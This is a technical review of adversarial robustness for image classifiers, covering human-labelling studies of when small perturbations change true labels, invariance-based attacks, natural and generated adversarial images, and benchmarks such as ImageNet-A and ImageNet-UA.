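Take an image x that people label y. Two distances describe what happens as the ball around x grows:

ε_c(x) = the smallest ‖δ‖ for which o(x + δ) ≠ y

ε*(x) = the smallest ‖δ‖ for which o(x + δ) is a label other than y

The constancy limit ε_c is the distance at which people first stop agreeing on y. The switch distance ε*, which comes from Tramèr and colleagues, is the distance at which they first agree on a different label. This gives three ranges for ε:

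- Below the constancy limit, every point in the ball keeps the label of its centre.
- Between the constancy limit and the switch distance, some points in the ball have no label, although a benchmark still expects the answer y there.
- From the switch distance upwards, the ball contains images that clearly belong to another class. A classifier that answers y throughout the ball is wrong about them.

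The middle range always exists if agreement among viewers changes gradually from one image to the next. On the way from a clear 3 to a clear 8, the share of people who see a 3 must fall below the threshold θ before the share who see an 8 can reach it, because θ is above one half.

Both distances vary from image to image. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple using a change of ℓ2 size 19, and a hermit crab with a strawberry using a change of size 22. Random noise of the same size is almost invisible. Pictures of small objects have especially short switch distances in ℓ2, because an attacker has to repaint only a few pixels.

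Measuring either distance exactly would require showing people every image in the ball. In practice, researchers build altered images and ask people to label them. If people see a new class at distance d, the switch distance is at most d. If they don't, an image that nobody has built may still change the label, just as a failed attack doesn't prove that a classifier is robust.

### How far apart the classes are

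Another way to look for a safe ε is to measure how close photographs of different classes come to each other. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, did this for four datasets. For every training image, they found the nearest training image with a different label, and they then repeated the search from every test image. The table gives the smallest ℓ∞ distances, next to the ε they took as typical. (Restricted ImageNet groups some of the ImageNet classes into a few broad ones.)

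| Dataset | Closest test–training pair | Closest training pair | Typical ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |

The SVHN training figure leaves out three of the 73,257 images: two copies of one picture with different labels, and one very noisy picture. Restricted ImageNet also had a few duplicates and noisy pictures.

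Balls around two images can't overlap if the images are more than 2ε apart, and all four datasets meet this condition. On CIFAR-10, the closest two training images from different classes differ by 54 brightness levels in at least one value, while 2ε is 16 levels. These distances provide evidence of separation, which the size of the natural-image set N couldn't.

Like Pal and colleagues, Yang and colleagues proved that such separation makes a robust classifier possible. If images of different classes are always at least 2r apart, a classifier that assigns each input to the class with the nearest member withstands any change smaller than r. They conclude that robustness and accuracy don't inherently conflict, and that networks lose accuracy because of current training methods. The robust training methods they tested left large gaps between training and test accuracy, which fits this explanation.

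The measurements cover only the pictures in these collections. Guth and colleagues' results imply that very faint photographs of different classes can be much closer together, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that such pairs may exist but be too rare to appear in a test set. ℓ∞ distance also depends only on the largest difference in any one pixel value, so two pictures that look nearly the same can be far apart because of one pixel.

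A more serious limitation is that the nearest photograph of another class need not be the nearest image that people would put in another class. The table describes samples from N, but label constancy depends on all of R, the set of recognisable images, which includes drawings, retouched pictures and attack images that can fill the gaps between photographs. The separation measured by Yang and colleagues is therefore good evidence that a classifier can reproduce the copied labels throughout the balls, but it doesn't show that those labels are correct.

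### Too sensitive or too invariant

An ordinary attack looks for a change that alters the classifier's answer but not the correct label. Tramèr and colleagues call the result a sensitivity-based adversarial example. They also study the opposite failure, an invariance-based adversarial example, in which a small change alters the label people give while the classifier's answer stays the same. Starting from a correctly classified image x, the altered image x′ must satisfy

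f(x′) = f(x), o(x′) ≠ o(x), o(x′) ≠ ⊥ and ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

Because o(x′) can't be ⊥, simply ruining the picture doesn't count.

Their main argument is that a fixed ε can't rule out both failures when the distance measure disagrees with human judgement. Suppose the pineapple image is at distance 19 from the goldfinch photograph, and a noisy copy of the photograph, still obviously a goldfinch, is at distance 25. A classifier robust up to distance 15 may still misclassify the noisy goldfinch. One robust up to 20 must also label the pineapple "goldfinch", because the pineapple is within that distance of the photograph.

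A classifier that is robust up to 20 must get the pineapple wrong, while one that is robust up to 15 may still get the noisy copy right for reasons other than its robustness. An ε that is too small is therefore safer than one that is too large, provided that nobody takes robustness inside the ball as evidence about images outside it.

A better distance measure would put every goldfinch image closer to the goldfinch photograph than any image of something else. Tramèr and colleagues proved that constructing such a measure is as hard as constructing a perfect classifier. With such a measure, a classifier could always give the right answer by copying the label of the nearest example.

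### Digits that change class

Tramèr and colleagues tested their argument on MNIST, the only dataset on which networks could withstand large changes. For each of 100 test digits, a program searched for the closest digit of another class, allowing small rotations and shifts, and then made the test digit more like it, within the limit. One of the researchers also altered digits by hand, in an image editor that enforced the limit. Forty people labelled a mix of altered and unaltered digits. An alteration succeeded if at least 70% of them gave the digit the same new label.

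| Alteration | Digits with a new label |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| ℓ0, by program | 55% |
| ℓ∞ of 0.3, by program | 21% |
| ℓ∞ of 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| ℓ∞ of 0.4, by program | 37% |
| ℓ∞ of 0.4, by hand | 88% |

The successful ℓ0 alterations changed about 26 of the 784 pixels on average. All the ℓ∞ alterations are far smaller than 0.737, the distance between the two closest training digits of different classes, so classes are much closer together in R than among the photographs.

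The difference between 26% and 88% for handmade digits probably comes from contrast. Most MNIST pixels are nearly black (0) or nearly white (1). At ε = 0.3, someone hiding a stroke can only dim it to 0.7 and brighten its surroundings to 0.3, which leaves a clear contrast of 0.4. At ε = 0.4, the contrast can shrink to 0.2. They can also add a new stroke at 0.4, which looks almost as bright as an old one dimmed to 0.6.

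A computer can easily undo these changes by rounding every pixel value to 0 or 1. For a purely black-and-white digit, rounding restores the original after any change below 0.5. *Robust Classification using Robust Feature Augmentation* (Eykholt, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) proposes this as a defence. With rounding, its adversarially trained network kept 87.13% accuracy under attack at ε = 0.35, compared with 34.88% for the network of Mądry and colleagues. But if someone has turned a 3 into an 8 within the limit, rounding brings back the 3, and the classifier gives an answer that people would reject. The benchmark counts that answer as correct because it uses the original digit's label.

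Robust classifiers agreed with people less often than an ordinary network did on the digits that people had relabelled. At ε = 0.3, the ordinary network agreed with people on 33% of these digits, and a network trained against PGD at the same ε agreed on none. At ε = 0.4, the figures were 51% and 16%. These percentages come from small sets of images, but the ordinary network did better than every robust classifier that Tramèr and colleagues tested.

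One network has a proof that, for at least 87% of test digits, it gives the correct test label to every image in the ball of radius ε = 0.4 around the digit. On the program's 100 altered digits, the network matched the original labels 96% of the time and people's labels 63%. On 50 handmade digits, it agreed with people only 12% of the time. The proof is mathematically correct, but it uses the original digit's label for the whole ball, and at ε = 0.4 that label is wrong for many images.

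Training with a smaller ε reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Networks trained at ε = 0.2 were still more vulnerable than an ordinary network to label-changing alterations of 0.3 or more. Robustness at 0.2 doesn't logically require errors at 0.3, so the extra vulnerability must be a side effect of how the networks learn.

Tramèr and colleagues suggest that MNIST is too uniform. Its digits are centred and upright, so a network can do well by using clues that have little to do with a digit's shape. For example, the number of pixels brighter than 0.5 is a fairly good clue to the digit 8, and it still works when pixel values change by up to 0.4. Test accuracy can't reveal this reliance because the test digits are centred and upright too. Rotating and shifting the digits during training brought the networks' answers closer to people's, but networks trained with a large ε still did worse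 than the ordinary network.

### CIFAR-10 at the usual limit

The usual CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255 is about a tenth of the smaller MNIST limit. Tramèr and colleagues cite studies in which changes of 25/255 reliably fooled people on CIFAR-10 and changes of 32/255 could turn an image of one class into another. Some defences aim for robustness at 32/255, which is probably too large a limit. Evidence of label changes at 8/255 came later, after networks had become more robust.

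In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a network that reached 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack, a record at the time. The attack made it misclassify 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three of the researchers and GPT-4 then labelled the altered versions of those images and rated their confidence. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one of the three researchers did so with high confidence.

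By this rule, 727 of the 2,629 images were invalid. Bartoldson and colleagues call 39% of these "deceptive" because most of the human raters gave them the same wrong label as the network. In the other invalid images, the raters couldn't clearly see any object. If the raters are right, about 2.8% of the test images have a switch distance of at most 8/255, and in about another 4.4% the attack left no clear label.

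The count of 727 could be too high or too low. The average person in the study labelled about 64% of the altered images correctly, 25% below the result on the unaltered versions. People therefore mislabelled more than a tenth of the unaltered images, and some "invalid" images may have been unrecognisable from the start. However, one confident person was enough to make an image valid, whereas the definition of R requires more than half of a crowd to agree. The study also examined only one altered version of each image and none of the 7,371 images that the network had classified correctly. The balls around those images may also contain label-changing points.

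Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that people would score 90.46% on the full set of attacked images, assuming that people correctly classify all 7,371 images the network got right. They also trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters and extrapolated from the results, predicting that accuracy would level off near 90% even with unlimited computing power and perfect artificial training images. They estimate that reaching human performance would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, while their best network needed somewhat more than 10^21.

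The agreement between the two 90% figures is less informative than it looks, because the human score depends on which network the attack targets. Attacks on ordinary networks hardly affect people, so the same calculation for one would probably give a higher human score, even though the ε-balls would be identical.

A classifier can score higher than people without contradicting them, because an image with no clear object has no correct label and the classifier can give it the original one. A classifier that always agrees with people has to lose points only on the deceptive images, which would limit its benchmark score to about 97%. Further searches could find more deceptive images and lower this limit. A classifier can exceed the limit only by being too invariant, like the MNIST networks that kept predicting the original digit.

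The best published network scores 75.28% under AutoAttack, still far below either figure. Bunzel identifies it as a WideResNet-94-16, a large convolutional network, with an added step called MeanSparse. It scores 93.6% on unaltered images, 5.9 points below the best ordinary classifier. All 98 robust CIFAR-10 models at this ε average 53.44%, and 30 ImageNet models at 4/255 average 46.69%.

The step that produced the record suppresses small variations in the network's internal values after training. *MeanSparse* (2024) reports that this raised a WideResNet-94-16's accuracy under a 50-step PGD attack from 76.36% to 78.21%, with almost no change in accuracy on unaltered images. These figures are higher than the AutoAttack score because PGD is a weaker attack.

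When Bartoldson and colleagues removed all 727 invalid images from the benchmark, their network's score rose from 73.71% to 79.49%. The network also misclassified 1,902 other images, in which at least some of the raters recognised the original object. Label constancy at 8/255 is therefore false for some CIFAR-10 images, but most of the measured errors are real.

### Why the direction of a change matters

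Fairly small changes to larger photographs can also change how people label them. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) altered 224 × 224 pixel colour images, showed each one to people for 200 milliseconds, and asked them to choose one of nine animal categories.

When the researchers used an adversarially trained network to choose changes of ℓ2 size 30, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original category. When the researchers aimed for a particular category, people chose it about 60% of the time, compared with 11% for random guessing. Changes of the same size based on an ordinary network had little effect on people, and random noise of up to size 30 didn't disturb recognition.

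Typical ImageNet images are about 130 apart, so moving an image into another category can take less than a quarter of the change needed to turn it into another photograph. A change of size 30 made by mixing in part of a real photograph from the target category had no clear effect. Changes generated with the robust network were much more efficient, and they concentrate on the features people use to recognise an animal.

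A change of size 30 is still large for a robustness test. It amounts to about 20 brightness levels per colour value, while the usual ImageNet limit of 4/255 allows an ℓ2 change of only about 6.1. Even with Gaziv and colleagues' most efficient network, changes had to reach a size of about 9 before more than 10% of people's answers matched the chosen target. Their results therefore don't show that the usual ImageNet limit is too large, though a better search could find smaller changes that alter the label.

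The viewing time was short, but times between 100 and 800 milliseconds gave similar results. This comparison matters because brief viewing alone can make people vulnerable to adversarial changes. Elsayed and colleagues showed 38 people pictures for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by flickering patterns, and asked them to choose between two classes. They used ten networks, with a blurring step that imitates the human eye, to find adversarial changes to the pictures of size 32/255 in ℓ∞.

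The changes made people less accurate. In sessions with cats and dogs, 29 of 35 people did worse on the altered pictures than on the unaltered ones. As a control, the researchers flipped each pattern upside down before adding it to the picture, which kept its strength but broke its match with the image. On average, people made more mistakes with the upright pattern than with the flipped one, so the mistakes didn't come only from lower image quality. When the correct answer wasn't available, slightly larger changes of 40/255 influenced which wrong answer people chose.

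Since unhurried viewers generally still saw the original class, these pictures keep their labels under the definition of R, even at 32/255, four times the usual CIFAR-10 limit. Other changes of that size may still alter the class people see. Elsayed and colleagues used ordinary networks to find their changes, and Gaziv and colleagues' comparison suggests that robust networks are much better at finding images that people put in another class. As classifiers become more robust, attacks on them will probably reveal more images whose copied label is wrong.

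### Whether the balls cover everything people recognise

Even if every label in the balls were correct, a classifier could be perfect inside them and still fail on other images that people recognise. Eykholt and colleagues make an assumption that would rule this out. They start from a set 𝒫 of "pure" inputs and assume that the images people can classify are exactly those within some distance δ of a pure input:

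R = union of B(x, δ) over all x in 𝒫

Here B(x, δ) contains only recognisable images, which excludes grey rectangles. The formula is trivially true if δ is large enough to span the whole cube, or if 𝒫 already contains every recognisable image. It is useful only if 𝒫 is a set of known images and δ is small enough that all images in each ball share one label. A classifier that is accurate and robust on 𝒫 at that radius would then classify every image in R correctly.

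If 𝒫 consists of photographs, small neighbourhoods around them don't include line drawings. An ordinary photograph of a cat almost certainly has a dark value, say 0.2 or less, somewhere that a black ink drawing of a cat has white paper, with a value of 1. The ℓ∞ distance between them is then at least 0.8. Without the restriction to recognisable images, a ball of that radius also contains the mid-grey rectangle. Even with the restriction, it contains many images of other things, since people already see new digits at a distance of 0.4.

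The problem is just as clear in ℓ2. If white paper fills 95% of a 224 × 224 drawing, and the cat photograph has an average pixel value of 0.5 in the same area, the two images are at least 189 apart. A ball around the photograph large enough to include the drawing would therefore also include typical photographs of dogs, trucks and other subjects, which are only about 130 away.

Adding drawings to 𝒫 doesn't help much. Moving a drawing sideways by the width of its lines changes some pixel values from 0 to 1, so the ℓ∞ distance between the two versions is 1. To keep δ small, 𝒫 would have to contain every drawing in every position, size and line thickness. The assumption would then hold only because 𝒫 already contained nearly everything it was supposed to cover.

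People can also recognise images after other changes that are too large to fit within a small neighbourhood of the original. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), six people sorted pictures covered with geometric patterns into ten classes, without a time limit. Their average accuracy stayed above 93% at every level of difficulty, while most of the networks became much less accurate, often starting at the easiest level.

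Some recognisable images may even be close to static. Gaziv and colleagues started from random grids and moved them an ℓ2 distance of 30 towards one of nine categories, and people chose the intended category about 70% of the time. A random grid with these dimensions is about 112 or more from any given photograph, so the altered grid is still at least about 82 away. But the viewers had to choose a category, and the researchers note that the images were often unconvincing for some categories, so not all of them would belong to R.

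Being robust inside the balls doesn't make a classifier agree with people outside them. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used the image generator BigGAN to make 1,008 pictures on which two robust ImageNet classifiers disagreed. One classifier might be confident that a picture showed a lion while the other was confident it showed a race car. Sixty people then chose between the two labels with no time limit, and ten of them judged each picture.

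The four classifiers matched individual people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, while the majority choice of the other viewers matched those choices 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. Even on pictures where all ten viewers agreed, the classifiers did no better than guessing.

The design explains part of this result. When two classifiers disagree about a two-way choice, a viewer's answer matches exactly one of them, so the average over the four classifiers had to be 50%. Any one classifier could still have been far from 50%. A classifier with the same category boundaries as people would have matched the viewers in most of its disagreements, and none of the four did.

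Results for 17 other robust classifiers are easier to interpret because these classifiers played no part in making the pictures. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, which is clearly better than guessing but below the 81.3% agreement between two people. Giving viewers only two labels to choose from may have made some ambiguous pictures seem more recognisable than they were, but the original four classifiers did no better than guessing even when viewers said they were certain.

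Reznik and colleagues point out that adversarial training directly constrains a classifier's category boundaries only near natural images. Among the 17 additional classifiers, they found no significant link between accuracy under attack and agreement with people.

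## Testing on natural images or on everything people recognise

A test that goes beyond small neighbourhoods needs another source of images. Testers can sample more images from the natural-image set N, which represents ordinary use. Or they can try to cover the recognisable-image set R, which includes drawings, costumes and odd camera angles whenever people can still name what is shown.

### The case for natural images

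Most pictures that reach a classifier come from people who aren't trying to fool it, and accuracy on N estimates how often the classifier is right for them. N also has a distribution that anyone can sample by taking more pictures. If a classifier labels 95% of 10,000 random photographs correctly, the margin of error is about 0.4 points. R has no comparable estimate, because images drawn uniformly from R would probably be faint figures in static.

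Accuracy on N matters for security too. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer and colleagues describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker alters nothing and hopes that an ordinary image will be misclassified. A defence that lowers accuracy on N makes this attack easier. Mądry and colleagues' standard CIFAR-10 network misclassified 4.8% of unaltered images, and their adversarially trained network misclassified 12.7%. An attacker submitting random unaltered images would need about 21 on average to fool the standard network and about 8 to fool the adversarially trained one.

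Some people try to fool image classifiers for fun. Gilmer and colleagues searched Twitter for pictures that had fooled "Not Hotdog", a phone app that decides whether a photograph shows a hot dog. The pictures they found included a granola bar, a traffic cone and a dachshund in a hot dog costume. The people who took them presumably had no special knowledge of machine learning.

### Errors among natural images

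Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, searched for such errors systematically. The result was ImageNet-A, a set of 7,500 unaltered photographs that fool classifiers. They built it in five steps:

1. They chose 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so that confusing two of them would be a gross error. Taking a Persian cat for a candle counts as gross, while mixing up two breeds of terrier does not.
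2. They downloaded photographs from iNaturalist and Flickr, where users had already named the contents. They avoided search engines that rank pictures with a neural network, because such a ranking could hide the pictures that networks get wrong.
3. Two versions of a common network, ResNet-50, classified ten crops of each photograph. The researchers deleted the photograph if any crop got the right label, or if either network gave the correct class more than 15% confidence.
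4. They kept at most 15 photographs of each kind of confusion, such as a Persian cat labelled as a lynx.
5. They picked clear photographs of a single class by hand.

They started with 81,413 photographs of dragonflies. A basic filter left 8,925, a shortlist narrowed those to 1,452, and they chose 80, though they could have chosen hundreds more.

DenseNet-121, which wasn't used to select the images, labelled about 2% of ImageNet-A correctly. This shows that different networks shared the same errors. An attacker in 2019 could have collected photographs that fooled one network and expected most of them to fool another. The 2% figure isn't an estimate of DenseNet-121's accuracy on N, because the selection removed nearly every image that a similar network could label correctly.

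Adversarial training against ten-step PGD barely improved a network's accuracy on ImageNet-A and cut its accuracy on ordinary photographs of the 200 classes from 89.22% to 81.88%. Larger networks and networks with an added attention mechanism did better on ImageNet-A. The mistakes often came from colour, texture or background. One network classified a dragonfly as a banana, presumably because there was a yellow shovel nearby, and a candle was classified as a "jack-o'-lantern" with 99.94% confidence.

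The 2% figure comes from networks of 2019, and the best current models seldom fail on easy pictures. *Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 vision-language models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try.

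The selection was much less strict than ImageNet-A's. Kelly and colleagues gave five models four tries each at every newly written question and kept the question if any of the twenty answers was wrong, whereas both ResNet-50 networks had to fail on all ten crops of an ImageNet-A photograph. The models also answer open questions instead of choosing from a list of classes, so the 2% and the 96% to 98% do not measure progress on the same test.

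The exam's other scores show how much unreliability a single try can miss. The questions come in families of four, an original and three close variants. When models had to be right consistently across repeated tries and all the variants, the five best averaged 85.8%. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) attributes the highest score, 92.4%, to GPT-6.2 Astra. An average over single tries is a reasonable measure for a user who asks once, but an attacker who can repeat or rephrase the question needs only one failure.

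Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Giving the models more time to reason helped much less with these questions than with text and symbols. The models therefore still struggle to recognise what a picture shows, even when people would find it trivial.

### What real attackers can submit

The strongest argument for testing on R is that an attacker can submit images outside N. Gilmer and colleagues allow adversarial examples anywhere in X and sort attackers by which inputs the attackers may submit. The last column of the table roughly translates their categories into the sets used here.

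| What the attacker may submit | Example | Images available |
|---|---|---|
| A given image with an undetectable change | none found | a tiny neighbourhood of N |
| A given image, changed in any way that keeps its content | a pirated broadcast of a boxing match | the part of R that shows the same content |
| Anything that looks like a real input | a banned person's disguise, which must fool face-recognition cameras without alarming the guards | N |
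| Anything with a certain kind of content | an advertisement in a spam image | R |
| Anything at all | a fake face that unlocks a stolen phone | X |

Gilmer and colleagues found more than fifty papers on defences that assume the attacker is given a random test image and can make only a small change to it, as measured by some norm. The closest of their attack categories to this setup is the undetectable change, for which they could find no convincing real case. Attackers may prefer a change that is harder to see, since people may take longer to notice it, but they will use a visible one if it works better.

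The usual examples in those papers are also weak. An attacker who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over or put a bag over it. These attacks work in any light and from any angle, whereas a small pattern of altered pixels may not. An attacker who gets a cash machine to misread a cheque gains little, because the bank will reverse the payment when a clerk looks at the picture.

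Other attackers do need a picture that people can recognise. Someone who posts an intimate photograph to harass a person wants viewers to know who is in it, but doesn't care whether they notice a border or a line across the background. The attack succeeds if the filter fails on any such version. The filter's designers therefore need it to classify every picture in which people would recognise the victim correctly, which is a requirement on R.

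Gilmer and colleagues tried a harmless version of this attack on Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST network, which nobody had broken within its ℓ∞ limit. They changed only the background, which they defined as all pixels more than two steps from any pixel brighter than 0.7. The digits stayed easy to read, but the network's accuracy fell to 0%. Another attack drew a line across the digit at a random angle. It needed no access to the network's parameters, and half the time it succeeded within six tries.

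The background changes were very large under every norm considered. A ball big enough to include them would also contain images of other digits, so a larger ε can't solve this problem.

### Generating new images that fool a classifier

An attacker can also work without an original image. Song and colleagues counted a realistic image as an error whenever the classifier disagreed with people, so they needed a way to produce new images whose correct labels they could predict. They used a generative adversarial network (GAN), which is a pair of networks trained against each other. A generator g turns a list of random numbers z and a requested label y into a picture, while a discriminator learns to tell these pictures from real ones. In their version, a helper classifier c also learns to predict the class of each picture, which encourages the generator to produce the requested class.

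To make a picture that people see as a 3 and the target classifier f calls an 8, the attack works as follows:

1. Draw a random list z⁰, from which the generator makes an ordinary 3.
2. Adjust z by gradient descent to reduce the loss

   −log f(8 | g(z, 3)) + λ₁ · d(z, z⁰) − λ₂ · log c(3 | g(z, 3))

3. Ask people what the resulting picture shows.

The first term of the loss falls as the target becomes more confident that the picture is an 8. The function d penalises any number in z that moves more than a small amount from its starting value, which keeps the search from ending at the same picture every time. The last term keeps the helper classifier's answer at 3. The search changes only z, not the generator or the target.

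The attack counted as successful if most of the five people who labelled the picture chose the requested label.

| Target classifier | Success of small changes | Success of generated images |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, certified at ε = 0.1 (Raghunathan) | at most 35.0% | 86.6% |
| MNIST, certified at ε = 0.1 (Kolter and Wong) | at most 5.8% | 88.8% |
| MNIST, adversarially trained | 10.4% | 85.2% |
| SVHN, adversarially trained | 59.9% | 84.2% |
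| CelebA faces, adversarially trained | 20.5% | 91.1% |

The two columns of percentages measure different things. The column for small changes gives the share of images on which an attack can succeed. The column for generated images gives the share that people labelled as the requested class, counting only images that fooled the classifier, so it doesn't show how many searches failed. The certificates also remain valid, because the generated digits lie outside the balls they cover.

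The human check made a large difference for some digits. When Song and colleagues asked the generator for a 1, people saw a 1 in only 48.3% of the pictures that fooled one certified network and 57.3% of those that fooled the other. In the remaining pictures, the generator may have failed to draw a 1.

The pictures were recognisable, but they did not quite pass for real data. When people saw a generated digit next to a real one, they picked out the generated digit 76.8% of the time, where chance would be 50%. They picked out digits altered with PGD 92.9% of the time when the changes were large enough to fool the same network about as often as the generated digits did. Many of the generated digits are therefore probably in R but at the edge of N or outside it.

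Dunn and colleagues changed the generator instead of searching for a suitable z each time. They first trained a GAN in the usual way, then continued its training with an extra loss:

f(x̂)_y − max over c ≠ y of f(x̂)_c

Here x̂ is a generated picture, y is the requested label, and f(x̂)_c is the target's score for class c. The loss is negative when a wrong class scores higher than y. Making a picture more deceptive tends to make it less realistic. When training started from a random generator, the gradients for deception and realism ended up pointing in nearly opposite directions.

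Three measures reduced the conflict. Training started with a generator that already produced realistic pictures. A combined loss gave little further reward once a picture had fooled the target. Only some training steps, chosen at random, used the deceptive loss, and the rest were ordinary GAN training. After this training, the generator could produce new attacks 400 to 2,000 times as fast as earlier methods.

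People confirmed the requested label for 80% of the generated pictures that fooled an MNIST network with certified robustness, and for 90% of those that fooled an ordinary network. When people were asked to find the one generated picture among ten, they missed it about half of the time if it was made to fool the certified network. They would have missed it 90% of the time if it had looked completely real.

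Dunn and colleagues also tried adversarial training against their own attack. In each round, they added 80,000 generated pictures to the training data and trained the classifier until it got almost all of them right. After 30 rounds, a freshly trained generator could still produce new kinds of picture that fooled the classifier. On ImageNet, BigGAN's pictures fooled a classifier more than 99% of the time after 40 training steps. No humans checked the labels for that figure, so it can't be compared with the 80% for MNIST.

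### A contest over unambiguous images

In 2018, Brown and colleagues proposed a bird-or-bicycle contest that would test classifiers on a deliberately clear part of R. The classifier must answer "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain". Google Research's *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* explains that using human judges lets attackers submit any picture, because the correct label no longer has to come from a nearby test image.

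A single confident mistake on an eligible picture breaks the classifier. Abstaining on an attacker's picture is always safe, so to stop a classifier from abstaining on everything, the rules require it to answer correctly on at least 80% of a private set of ordinary bird and bicycle photographs. Attackers get the full code and parameters. The first classifier to remain unbroken for 90 days would win half of the prize money.

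An eligible picture has to pass a unanimous vote and meet the contest's limits on drawings, cropping and hidden parts. Every judge has to answer "definitely yes" for one class and "definitely no" for the other, so a photograph of a bicycle with a bird sticker on it is ineligible. A defender who still finds the picture ambiguous can appeal to a review board.

Brown and colleagues planned a warm-up with three fixed attacks before the main contest. Two make small pixel changes, and the third rotates and shifts the picture. An ordinary ResNet scored 100% without an attack and 1.6% under one of the pixel attacks, counting only the 80% of pictures where it was most confident. An entry from December 2019 by Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato scored 100% against every attack on the list.

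We can learn little about R from this result. Brown and colleagues had already shown that both pixel attacks can be stopped, without making the classifier any better, by a few lines of code that add random noise to the picture and round the output to 0 or 1. They designed the main contest to defeat such tricks, but it seems never to have started. Its project page still describes it as in preparation, and Good First Issue's *openphilanthropy/unrestricted-adversarial-examples* dates the last change to the code to September 2020.

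### Tests that cover part of R

Other researchers have widened the test while keeping labels easy to obtain. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, proposed ImageNet-UA, which tests a classifier against attacks it was not trained on. The original version has six attacks. One makes small ℓ1 changes, one warps the picture, and one alters the numbers that JPEG compression stores. The other three add fog, snow or a striped texture, with details chosen to mislead the classifier as much as possible.

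For each attack A, a network gets the score

UAR(A) = 100 × (sum of its accuracies at six strengths of A) / (sum of the best accuracies from training against A)

A score of 100 means the network does as well against an attack as networks trained on that attack. The mean score in the table is the average over the six attacks. The table covers networks for 100 ImageNet classes. For ℓ∞, ε is in brightness levels.

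| Training | Ordinary accuracy | Score against ℓ∞ | Mean score, six unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| ℓ∞, ε = 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| ℓ∞, ε = 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| ℓ2, best setting | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |

Adversarial training clearly helps against attacks it didn't include. But raising ε from 4 to 32 improved the ℓ∞ score and lowered the mean score, so a model can do better inside the ε-ball while doing worse elsewhere in R. Gilmer and colleagues similarly complain that the field's best solutions to the ε-ball problem came from training directly on it, although Goodfellow and colleagues had meant it as a toy problem whose solution might carry over to others.

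ImageNet-UA still takes its labels from the original photographs. Kang and colleagues stop increasing an attack's strength when the pictures start to confuse people, or earlier if a trained network's accuracy falls below 25%. This makes wrong labels less likely, although they don't check each picture. A later version of the paper, *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen* (2019), offers nineteen attacks, eighteen of them new.

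Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, set the limit by experiment. They argue that a vision component for a task such as driving should cope with any change that doesn't affect people, and they turn this into two requirements:

- Correctness preservation: accuracy on changed pictures must be at least as high as on the originals.
- Prediction preservation: the component must keep its original answers on changed pictures at least as often as it does when the change is minimal. This needs no correct labels.

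Both apply only within the range of changes that people tolerate. Hu and colleagues measure a change by Δ_v, which is 0 if the change is invisible or improves the picture and approaches 1 as the visual information disappears. They compute Δ_v from existing image-quality formulas, which match human judgement better than pixel distances do.

About 2,000 people took part in the experiments. They saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and said whether it contained a car. The researchers tested eight kinds of change, including frost, blur and noise, with 1,000 pairs of original and changed pictures for each kind. They looked for the Δ_v at which people's accuracy fell significantly. For frost, it was 0.84 on ImageNet pictures and 0.61 on the much smaller CIFAR-10 pictures, so a limit from one collection doesn't carry over to another.

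A network can fail the requirements even when the data are consistent with no loss of accuracy. With Gaussian noise in the tolerated range, ResNet-50's accuracy on images of cars was 0.45 points lower than on the originals, with a standard error of 0.61 points. It failed because the rule requires 95% confidence that there is no loss, and the upper confidence limit on the loss was about 1.5 points. A larger sample would show whether the noise lowers its accuracy.

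Hu and colleagues tested 13 image classifiers and report finding weaknesses that earlier methods missed. But their test averages results over random frost, so it measures reliability in bad weather better than resistance to an attacker who can choose the worst frost pattern. The 200-millisecond limit also makes the tolerated range narrower than R, which allows people unlimited time.

### Objections to testing on R

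One objection is that R has no agreed distribution, so "accuracy on R" has no fixed meaning. Hu and colleagues avoid this problem by choosing a distribution of ImageNet pictures with random changes of known kinds. The contest avoids it by looking for a single mistake, which requires no average. But such a search can't rank two broken classifiers, even if one fails a thousand times as often as the other, and a classifier that survives may have faced only weak attackers.

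Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote *Motivating the Rules of the Game*, added a section to the paper in which he disagrees with his co-authors about how to count errors. They suggest that a classifier with errors in a larger volume of the input space should be easier to attack. Goodfellow replies that volume is usually irrelevant. He argues that the frequency of errors matters in ordinary use, while under attack it matters more whether errors are easy to find, easy to repeat and common to many models. For example, the fast gradient sign method tests one point per image, which has no volume, and finds an error there in most undefended networks.

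Goodfellow would therefore choose between classifiers by estimating how often an attacker will be present. If E_N is the error rate on ordinary images, E_A the error rate under attack and q the share of inputs that come from attackers, the expected error rate is

(1 − q) · E_N + q · E_A

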